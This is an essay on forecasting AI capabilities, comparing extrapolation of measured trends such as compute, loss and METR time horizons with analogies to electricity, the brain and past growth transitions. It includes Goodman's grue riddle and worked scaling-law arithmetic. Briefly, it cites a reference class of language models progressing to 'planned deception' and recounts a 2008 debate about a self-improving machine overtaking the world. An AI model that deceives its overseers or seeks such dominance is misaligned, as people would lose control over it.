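# Predicting AI from its own measured trends or from analogies with other domains

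## Two arguments about future AI and the premise between them

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. No accepted theory of intelligence lets them calculate this, so they work mostly from records of what has already happened. Some use extrapolation, extending into the future the trend in a quantity measured on AI systems, such as the amount of computing used to train them. Others argue by analogy. They compare AI with something outside AI whose history is known, such as electric power or the human brain, and expect AI to follow a similar course.

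The two arguments can point to very different futures. Someone who knows how slowly electric motors changed factories may expect decades to pass before AI matters much to the economy, while someone watching a measure of AI progress double every few months may expect upheaval within a few years. Part of this disagreement is only apparent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is dating an ability and the economist is dating its effect on society. But there is still a real disagreement about whether AI's own record is a better guide than the history of other things, and whether a forecaster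 who sticks to that record really avoids comparing different kinds of thing.

### The arguments written out

In its usual form, the argument from extrapolation runs:

1. A quantity measured on AI systems has grown at a certain rate.
2. The causes of that growth will continue.
3. So the quantity will reach a given level by a given date.

The argument from analogy runs:

1. AI resembles X in certain respects.
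2. X had a certain outcome.
3. So AI will have that outcome too.

In both arguments, the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Extrapolation is a form of *induction*, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, every copper wire tested so far has conducted electricity, so the next one will. When a quantity is growing, the forecaster expects the pattern of growth to stay the same. A quantity that starts at Q and doubles every d months will reach Q × 2^(t/d) after t months, provided that d stays constant.

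An *analogical argument* infers that one thing has a property because another thing, similar in some respects, has it. Its strength depends more on whether the similarities are relevant to the outcome than on how many there are. Sarma and colleagues give the example of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Like electricity, AI can be used in nearly every industry, but that similarity alone doesn't explain a delay. The economic historian Paul David traced much of the delay to the factory buildings. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, and the big gains came only after they rearranged the factory around small motors on separate machines. If he is right, the analogy is good to the extent that firms must also rearrange their work before AI brings large productivity gains.

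Sarma and colleagues object that software spreads almost instantly, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the delay with electricity came after factories had begun to adopt it, and the number of users is not evidence of how much more they produce.

A forecaster can compare AI with several past cases instead of one. A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. The textbook chapter *Forecasting*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, recommends using the average of three to five similar cases as a baseline. To estimate how quickly AI might pass from safe to dangerous, it suggests looking at language models' progress from basic text to planned deception, nuclear technology's passage from peaceful to military use, and the spread of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Its illustrative estimate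 is two to five years. But more than six years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb in 1945, and civilian nuclear power came after the bomb. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are included and the starting date chosen for each.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators popularized the distinction between the inside and outside views. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* reasons from the details of the case at hand. One who takes the *outside view* sets those details aside and asks how a reference class of similar cases turned out. A city planning a tram line takes the inside view when it adds up the cost of track, vehicles and labour, and the outside view when it looks up how far other cities overran their budgets. The outside view is known for correcting wishful planning, so people on opposite sides of arguments about AI like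 to claim it. Both sides can do so honestly, because someone who extends a curve of past AI models is using those models as the reference class, and someone who brings up electricity is using past technologies. The advice to "take the outside view" doesn't settle which class to use, and the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008.

### The curves, and why people trust them

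Most extrapolations about AI start from one of three data series. One is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. According to Sarma and colleagues, training compute for the most advanced models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

Loss is a model's average prediction error on text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements of loss under an equivalent name, log-perplexity.

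*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to about 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

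There are good reasons to take such curves seriously. They consist of measurements, which other people can check and correct. Sarma and colleagues point out that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and training compute, have stayed consistent while compute grew by several orders of magnitude. They also note that separate series can corroborate or contradict one another. Extrapolations of fast curves can also be tested quickly, which is true of few comparisons with the steam engine. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a forecaster who has missed a slowdown will soon find out. *Forecasting* concludes that major shifts in the pattern of development are rare, and that anyone who departs from the recent pattern needs strong evidence.

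Predicting AI from its own measured trends is also attractive because the measurements and the predictions seem to be about the same kind of thing, AI models. Nobody has to decide whether a language model is more like a dynamo or a brain.

### The premise that extrapolation leaves out

If a child grows six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, extending that trend to the age of thirty adds another 1.2 metres. Nobody makes this forecast, even though it uses excellent measurements of the same child, because people have seen other children grow up and know that growth stops. A forecast based on a subject's own past growth is therefore reliable only if the subject remains the kind of thing that grows in that way.

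The difficulty is greater with AI, because no single thing is growing. A curve of AI progress plots many separate systems, which different companies built at different times and partly by different methods. These systems are all called "frontier models", but the term means little more than "the most capable models at the time". Whatever leads the field in 2030 will be a frontier model by definition, however its makers build it, so calling it one gives no reason to expect it to continue the earlier models' curve.

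The full argument from extrapolation therefore has an extra step:

1. A quantity measured on AI systems has grown at a certain rate.
2. The causes of that growth will continue.
3. Future systems belong with the measured ones: the same causes will act on them in the same way, and the measurement will mean the same thing when applied to them.
4. So the quantity will reach a given level by a given date.

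The added step may be called the same-kind premise. It differs from the premise that the causes will continue, and it can be false even if that premise is true. Companies might keep adding money, chips and researchers at the same pace but switch to a training method that turns those inputs into ability much faster or much more slowly. Or the method might stay the same while models become so well adapted to a particular test that a high score no longer reflects the ability it once did.

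OpenAI's loss figures show how wrong a forecast can be when a trend changes. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of OpenAI models released since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the end of 2025, a forecaster extending some three years of orderly data would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 over the following year, and would have been badly wrong by the summer.

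That forecaster can now extend either the steep slope of 2026 or the average slope since 2022. The average might be the more cautious choice, because the series has only 13 models, all from one company, and the steep part has even fewer. But if OpenAI changed something in 2026 that it will keep, the average should not include the older models. The forecaster has to judge whether the next models will follow the 2026 trend or the trend of the whole series. More measurements of the old models would not settle this, because they would not show whether those models are still relevant.

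The same choice arises with the time horizon. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, nearly twice the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report. Extrapolating from AI's own record, they expected AI to manage week-long projects by the late 2020s on the slower trend, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 on a faster one.

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data, even though from a distance they look like a collection aimed at particular abilities. If he is right, models from different years are alike in what matters most, which supports the same-kind premise that an extrapolation needs. But this likeness doesn't determine how fast models improve, since the models whose loss began to fall seven times faster in 2026 were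 also trained to predict data.

Extrapolating from the AI models of 2026 to those of 2028 assumes that the two will be alike in the ways that matter, just as an analogy with electricity assumes that AI and electricity will be. The extrapolation is much better supported, because successive models share much of their construction, their makers know most of what changed between them, and forecasters can check their predictions against each release. But forecasters still have to judge which similarities matter. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the classic demonstration that past data alone cannot settle this.

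### The case for looking outside AI

If the forecaster has to make comparisons anyway, there is less reason to refuse comparisons with other domains, and for some questions nothing else is available. The record of AI progress is short, and the time horizon hasn't levelled off yet, so the record can't show how long such growth tends to last. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limits of trend extrapolation, which assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Other technologies have complete or nearly complete histories, so a forecaster who wants to know how rapid growth usually ends has to look at them.

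Even the defence of extrapolation relies partly on an analogy with other fields. Sarma and colleagues say one strength of extrapolation is that similar methods did reasonably well in neighbouring fields, and their example is Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This is an argument from a reference class: the method worked for chips, AI progress is like chip progress, so the method should work for AI.

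A single forecast often contains both arguments. The well-known "biological anchors" model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, is an example. *Forecasting* describes the model as estimating how much computation the human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network to match the brain, and finally when someone could afford that much. The last step extends measured trends in prices, efficiency and spending, but the estimate of the amount of computation needed comes from a comparison with the brain. Cotra's median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues say the model assumes, without demonstrating, that matching the brain's computation produces human-level ability. Better data on computing costs can improve the extrapolation but cannot establish that assumption.

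Analogies are too easy to find. Someone who wants AI to look slow can choose electricity, and someone who wants it to look fast can choose the smartphone, without having to explain the choice. Extrapolators also have some freedom in choosing what to measure and which years to include, but the measurements limit them more. An analogy deserves weight when its author can say what caused the outcome in the earlier case and point to the same cause in AI. The account of the factory buildings at least tries to do this, unlike a bare statement that AI is "like electricity".

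### A month of skilled work

A concrete example is the question of when AI will complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working month. In November 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of roughly 27 hours.

At 2,000 working hours a year, a month is about 167 hours, a little over six times the starting figure. These hours are the person's time, and a model may take far less. "Complete" here means succeeding half the time. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the horizon at 80% success, which is shorter and would put the date later.

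The 27-hour starting point is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

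The same-kind premise applies to the tasks as well as to the models. A month-long project might be a series of day-long tasks, in which case a model that can do those tasks should eventually be able to do the project. Or it might require things that a day-long task rarely tests, such as noticing in the third week that the plan from the first week was a mistake. The 27-hour figure from Kinniment and colleagues comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which depends on judgement, and that its staff found none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the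 benchmark curves imply. The answer to the question for tasks like METR's may therefore differ a good deal from the answer for a month's work that a software company would give an employee.

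## Deciding whether future systems are the same kind of thing

More measurements, however precise, cannot establish that future systems will be the same kind of thing as the systems measured. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in the 1950s with an example about the colour of emeralds.

### Goodman's riddle

If every emerald examined so far were green, most people would conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman made up the word "grue", which he defined using a future date *t*. A thing examined before *t* is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue.

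Every emerald examined so far is grue, since people examined it before *t* and found it green. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". However, an emerald first dug up after *t* will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. Nobody expects it to be blue, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the reasoning.

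A rule about the form of definitions can't exclude "grue" and keep "green". The definition of "grue" contains a date while "green" seems to be just the name of a colour, but Goodman showed that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. He defined a second word, "bleen", to mean blue if examined before *t*, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" contains the date. Each pair of words defines the other by the same formula.

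Goodman called a property *projectible* if observed cases of it support predictions about unobserved ones. His riddle is to explain why green is projectible and grue is not.

An AI version is easy to build. A month is *tenfold* if the time horizon of the best models grows that month at the rate METR has recently measured, about ten times a year, and *flat* if the horizon doesn't grow. A month is *tenflat* if it is before 2028 and tenfold, or in 2028 or later and flat. Every month on METR's recent trend is both tenfold and tenflat. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, both descriptions lead to a horizon of about 350 hours at the end of 2027. A year later, the horizon is about 3,500 hours if months continue to be tenfold, but still about 350 if they continue to be tenflat.

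A forecaster who only wants to know about the working month of 167 hours can ignore this rival, because both curves pass 167 hours during 2027. But if the break comes at the start of March 2027 instead, the second curve stops at about 50 hours. The forecaster can't tell the two apart using measurements from November 2026.

Forecasters can't reject every hypothesis that predicts a bend in a trend, because some of them are true. Children stop growing, and the loss of OpenAI's models started to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, though anyone who had proposed that in 2025 would have sounded like someone proposing grue. Forecasters need a way to distinguish the bends they have a reason to expect from the ones they don't.

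### What makes a property projectible

Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. He held that when two conflicting generalizations both fit the evidence, we should prefer the one whose terms have the longer record of use in predictions. This gives the right result for emeralds, because people had used "green" in predictions for thousands of years and nobody had used "grue". But the rule describes a habit without explaining why the habit works. It is also little help with AI. Researchers proposed the time horizon only in 2025, so it has hardly had time to become entrenched. Loss has a longer history, but preferring it for that reason would have misled a forecaster at the end of 2025.

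The philosopher W. V. Quine connected projectibility with kinds, arguing that green emeralds resemble one another in a way that grue ones don't. *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he says that people start with an animal sense of similarity, which natural selection has presumably made fairly reliable, and that science gradually replaces it with standards drawn from theory. One of his examples is the marsupial mouse, which zoologists group with the kangaroo because of its ancestry, although it looks much more like an ordinary mouse. Quine thought that scientists in a mature field could eventually drop the general notion of similarity and talk about mechanisms instead.

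AI models don't fit easily into a natural kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural grouping reflects the structure of the world rather than what people want or do. Companies, however, design models to sell and decide what to call them. The philosopher Richard Boyd gives a less restrictive account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, and a member can lack a few of them. In a species, for example, interbreeding and common descent keep the properties together.

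Recent language models look a lot like this. One that writes good code is usually good at mathematics and science questions too. These abilities cluster because companies train on overlapping text, buy similar chips, copy each other's published methods and hire each other's staff. While this continues, a forecaster can expect the next model to have most of the cluster. If one company adopted a different kind of training, its models might be very good at some of these things and poor at others, and earlier models would be a worse guide to them.

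The philosopher of science John Norton denies that Goodman found a new problem. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2003) argues from the symmetry between the two pairs of words. If the symmetry were perfect, every fact one could state about green would have an exact counterpart about grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" would then probably be two notations for the same facts, and there would be no need to choose between them. In physics, for example, adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes its value at every point but not how any planet moves, because motion depends only on differences in potential.

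Other facts usually break the symmetry. Norton compares gravity with electricity. With the constants set to one, the potential at a distance *r* from a unit mass is −1/*r*, and the potential at the same distance from a unit positive charge is +1/*r*. Changing the sign turns one formula into the other, but they describe different things, since masses attract and like charges repel. For emeralds, chemistry breaks the symmetry. Traces of chromium or vanadium make the stone green, regardless of when someone first looks at it.

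In a separate paper of the same year, Norton set out a *material theory of induction*, which holds that whether an induction is good depends on facts about its subject, not on a universal rule. A few samples of bismuth that melt at 271 °C are enough to show that bismuth melts at 271 °C, because chemists know that samples of an element generally share a melting point. An inference of the same form from a few samples of wax that melt at 91 °C shows very little about other wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

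"Frontier model" is closer to "wax" than to "bismuth", since the mix of data, network design and training keeps changing. Norton's theory also explains why predicting a slowdown in 2028 isn't silly in the way that predicting "tenflat" is. No known fact connects New Year's Day 2028 with how well models learn, but a shortage of chips or money could slow the trend. Of the accounts above, this one is the most useful to a forecaster, because it helps identify which facts matter. It is also the hardest to apply, since someone has to know those facts about systems that don't exist yet.

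### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel studied this difficulty in biology and social science in the book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Toxicologists give a chemical to rats to learn what it does to people. The result is useful only if rats and people respond in the same way. To know that, it seems, the toxicologists would already have to know how people respond, and then they wouldn't need to test rats. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*.

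The same argument applies to AI. It seems that a forecaster would have to test the models of 2028 to check that they turn training into ability in the same way as those of 2026, and would then no longer need the curve.

Steel thinks the circle can be broken, because comparing two systems doesn't require knowing everything about both. Aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on peanuts and maize, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in mice. Researchers learned which animal people resemble, without feeding people the poison, by comparing how the livers of the three species process it. They found that mice have an unusually effective enzyme for disposing of the dangerous by-product, and that people are more like rats at that step. The researchers could skip steps at which the species were unlikely to differ, as well as earlier steps whose combined effect would show up at a later one.

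AI companies can do something similar by trying a new method on small models before a large training run and checking whether the gains still grow with size. If they do, the company has learned something about next year's model before building it. This works less well for people outside the company, who may not know that the method changed, and it works only for systems whose ingredients already exist. The toxicologists could study people, but a forecaster asking about 2030 may be asking about a training method that nobody has invented. Steel's solution therefore supports short extrapolations much better than long ones.

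### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what counts as similar

Hanson and Yudkowsky had much the same problem in 2008, when they argued about whether a machine that improved itself could overtake the rest of the world within days or weeks. Hanson, an economist, expected the arrival of machine intelligence to resemble earlier jumps in the rate of growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought these comparisons were worthless.

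The background was an essay that Yudkowsky had published in June. *Seq Rerun Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarizes its claim that two things may look alike without working alike, so studying one tells you about the other only if they are similar at a deep level. Yudkowsky's example was a computer chip, which adds numbers because an engineer who understood addition arranged the transistors to do it, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. Yudkowsky allowed that resemblance could be trusted between separate products of the same causes, such as one year's Christmas shopping and the next.

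In the essay, Yudkowsky mainly criticized the hope that an artificial neural network would become intelligent because the brain is also a network of neurons. That choice of target looks worse now that neural networks do a great deal of intelligent work, even though the people who trained them did not first have a theory of intelligence. He can still fairly answer that their likeness to the brain is not what made them work, and that many networks with the same likeness could do nothing of interest. But he was too strict in demanding that we understand how a thing works inside before predicting anything about it.

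Yudkowsky (2008) gave a more careful version in November, in *The Weak Inside View*. Yudkowsky explained that an inference looks superficial when it extends a pattern at one level across a change in the causes one level down. For example, in 2008 Yudkowsky would not have bet against someone who extended the Moore's law trend to 2015. But human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced that trend. Extending it past the arrival of machines that think a million times faster assumes that the pattern will continue after its cause has changed. Yudkowsky predicted only that progress would then speed up, without saying by how much, which is why the title calls the view "weak".

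One commenter, Russell, objected that engineers already relied on computers to design chips, and needed more of this help with each generation just to keep the doubling time the same. He added that people who had second-guessed the graph had mostly been wrong. This is a good objection, because a cause can change a great deal while the trend hardly moves if the problems are getting harder at the same time. Yudkowsky replied with a more extreme case. If machines could do ten million years of thinking in a decade, he argued, it would be strange for chips to be only a hundred times faster at the end of it.

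Hanson, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, rejected the division into surface and deep similarities. Every comparison keeps some details and leaves out others, a selection Hanson called an *abstraction*, and in Hanson's view a detail's importance depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know how hard a hammer hits needs its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils, while volume and mass are enough to judge how hard it is to carry. A hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colours, which is irrelevant to someone packing a toolbox but matters to someone decorating a wall. For predicting the arrival of machine minds, Hanson claimed, the useful abstractions came from economists' research on innovation and growth, and by those standards the earlier transitions were similar in the ways that mattered.

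Yudkowsky first responded, in a comment, that the beginning of life resembled no earlier event, so nobody could have predicted it by comparing whole events. But the atoms involved behaved just like other atoms. Someone who understands the parts of an unfamiliar system may therefore be able to work out what the whole will do.

Yudkowsky (2008) replied at greater length the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, arguing that an abstraction is never neutral, because it marks certain things as worth grouping together for prediction. A writer who applies the single word "singularity" to the human brain, farming, industry and self-improving AI has already assumed most of the conclusion that they will behave alike, so one should always ask where the grouping came from. One can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or from the chemistry of the poison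 and the working of nerves and muscles, even without having seen anyone drink it. Hanson's own example of fitting a tool in a box seemed to need the second kind of knowledge. Volume and mass are not enough to predict how easily a tool fits, since a ten-foot pin can be small in both and still be hard to pack, and understanding the causes shows what those measures leave out.

Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested the abstractions of growth economics over decades. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, on 3 December, he added that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should try them on nearby subjects, where there is plenty of evidence, before trusting them on distant ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions that could have been tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough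 to go on.

Yudkowsky's last contribution to this thread, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, returns to Goodman's problem by arguing that past data usually verify several abstractions at once. The record of Moore's law fits the statements that computing power grows with time, with investment, and with how much researchers think, because all of these rose together over the decades on record. The statements fit the same data, as "green" and "grue" do, but all of them are reasonable. If researchers' minds now ran a million times faster, the first statement would still imply that chips double in speed every eighteen months. The third, read most crudely, would imply that they double in less than a minute, the time researchers would need for eighteen months of thought.

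Hanson is right that every forecast depends on a choice of abstraction, including one that extends a curve of "frontier models", and Yudkowsky is right that the choice may already contain the forecast. They agreed more than their tone suggests, since Hanson, when pressed, defended the comparison with past growth on causal grounds, arguing that in both cases capacity depends on accumulated knowledge and gains feed back into growth. They disagreed about what justifies using an abstraction. Hanson wanted a record of success on nearby cases, which resembles Goodman's entrenchment but adds testing. Yudkowsky wanted an account of the causes in the case at hand, and would accept a new abstraction. The measured trends in AI meet Hanson's requirement fairly well for the next few models, since each release tests them, but they meet Yudkowsky's only while the causes behind them stay roughly the same.

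### Three criteria and four systems

There are at least three criteria for deciding whether two AI systems are the same kind of thing. They meet the *structural criterion* if their makers built and trained them in the same way. They meet the *functional criterion* if they do the same work or take the same tests. They meet the *generating-process criterion* if their capabilities have the same causes, namely the same sort of investment, chips, research and training methods. This last criterion is close to Yudkowsky's rule about Moore's law.

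Comparing four systems with GPT-4, the system already measured, shows how the criteria differ. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It is a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all language models, and it got most of its ability from learning to predict text. The first system to compare is GPT-2, OpenAI's much smaller model from 2019. The second is a reasoning model, which starts out like GPT-4 and then goes through heavy reinforcement learning, in which it works through problems at length and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The third is a team of agents, a group of model copies that divide up a task and check each other's work. The fourth is a hypothetical model that keeps learning from its work after release.

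| Compared with GPT-4 | Structural | Functional | Generating process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Same design, far smaller | Takes some of the same tests, fails nearly all | Same, at an earlier stage |
| Reasoning model | Same network, extra stage of training | Same | Same companies and chips, new source of gains |
| Team of agents | Same parts, different whole | Same, unless cost matters | Gains also come from adding copies |
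| Continual learner | Different, since training never ends | Same tests, but the score keeps changing | Gains also come from use |

GPT-2 is the easiest system to include if we judge by structure and the hardest if we judge by function, since it can do little that anyone would pay for. But companies got from GPT-2 to GPT-4 largely by scaling up the same method with more data and chips, so GPT-2 belongs on a curve meant to show the effect of scale.

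The functional verdict on the reasoning model is clear, but the others depend on how closely one looks. In broad terms nothing changed, since the same companies were still spending growing sums on similar chips. But they had also found a second way to turn computing into ability, which they could expand quickly because they had spent so little on it before. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't settle which level of detail to use, because there is always a more detailed one. The forecaster has to pick the level at which a change would alter the rate of progress.

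A team of agents can take the same test as a single model, and a customer who receives working software may not care which one wrote it. But the team's score is harder to place on a trend line, because a company can quickly double the size of the team without training anything. A rising score may show that models are getting better or only that the company paid for more copies. A forecaster who mixes teams and single models in one series should at least hold the cost per task fixed.

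All three criteria would be hard to apply to the continual learner. A test score describes GPT-4 for as long as anyone uses that version, but a continual learner's score might be out of date within days, and the learner could learn from the test itself. Two copies that worked for different firms would become different from each other. Its ability would also depend on how much work people gave it, which is not among the causes of the existing curves. Some forecasters expect a new kind of AI, roughly like this one, to make current trends irrelevant, but by the functional criterion it might still be what those trends were supposed to predict.

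### The same kind for which prediction?

Whether two systems are the same kind of thing depends on the quantity being predicted, so none of these verdicts is correct in general, for the reason Hanson gave about hammers. An engineer who wants to know how much memory a reasoning model needs can treat it as the same kind of thing as GPT-4, because memory depends on the size and design of the network. Someone extending a loss curve shouldn't group the two together, because reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to predict ordinary text and can make it worse at doing so. The reasoning model clearly belongs on a curve of time horizons, though it may not follow the old slope.

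The same-kind premise can be stated fairly exactly once there is a quantity to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon *H* depends on training compute *C* by the formula *H* = *aC*^*b*. If compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon grows tenfold, then 5^*b* = 10, so *b* is about 1.43. The premise that the causes of growth will continue means that *C* keeps growing fivefold a year. The same-kind premise is that *a* and *b* stay the same for the new systems, and that *H* still measures the same ability.

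Now suppose that companies adopt a new training method with a *b* of 0.7, and that *a* changes just enough for the new curve to start from the same 27 hours. They spend as much as before, but the horizon grows only about threefold a year and reaches 167 hours around the middle of 2028 instead of in 2027. A method that raised *a* without changing *b* would increase the horizon once, after which it would grow at the old rate. Real progress also has other causes, including better algorithms, and the same distinction applies to them.

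The question about the working month requires two of the criteria. The functional criterion determines what counts as an answer. If a team of agents or a continual learner completes month-long software tasks half the time, then AI can complete them, however the system works. The generating-process criterion determines whether METR's curve is a good guide to when this will happen. If a team reached 167 hours early by using a thousand times as many copies, a forecaster who had extended a curve of single models would have predicted too late a date, even if they were right about single models.

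## Projecting training compute and model loss

Before the time horizon existed, forecasters mostly extended the curves of training compute and loss. They can combine the two by forecasting the compute of a future training run and then using a scaling law to predict its loss. Sarma and colleagues note that compute trends follow from hardware economics and investment, while scaling laws are regularities that researchers found by experiment. Forecasting compute therefore assumes that the causes of its growth will continue, and predicting loss from compute relies on the same-kind premise.

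### A trend in chips and money

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks thousands of models, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth.

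Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute into three sources. In data going back to 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

These figures depend on whether investors keep paying, whether factories can supply the chips and how long a company will wait for a model, not on how models learn. A company that trains for too long ends up with a model built on old chips and methods, and a rival that starts later can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months, and that frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If it stopped growing and nothing else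 changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Companies could make up the difference with more chips, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two leading companies began with a fifth of the world's compute and kept up those rates, they would have about 80% of it within five years, leaving little room to keep growing faster than the total. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

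The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But that spending also covers research and serving customers, so it doesn't show how large the largest training runs are. Epoch AI acknowledges that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025. The largest run it lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold growth a year from that date implies a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but outsiders cannot check this until a company publishes enough information to estimate the compute used in such a run.

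### From compute to loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

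*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody's writing is completely predictable. The *N* term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the *D* term is the extra loss from limited training. The team's constants, now of historical interest, were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

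For example, their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. Growing fivefold a year for two years would multiply that by 25. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so each would increase fivefold, to 350 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens. The parameter and token terms in the loss formula would then fall to 0.048 and 0.104, which, added to the irreducible loss, give a predicted loss of about 1.84.

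In the example, 25 times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.09, but the loss is an average per token, so the effect compounds over a text. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), when the loss falls by Δ*L*, a text of *n* tokens becomes *e*^(*n*Δ*L*) times more probable. Here, each token becomes about 10% more probable on average, and a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 12,000 times more probable.

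The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their fit to these points gave *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the discrepancy arose because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made their software stop before it found the best fit. Rounding the constants for publication added to the error.

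Two features of the published estimates had suggested a problem. The margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

| Constants | Loss of Chinchilla | Loss with 25 times the compute | Loss of a perfect predictor |
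|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.82 |

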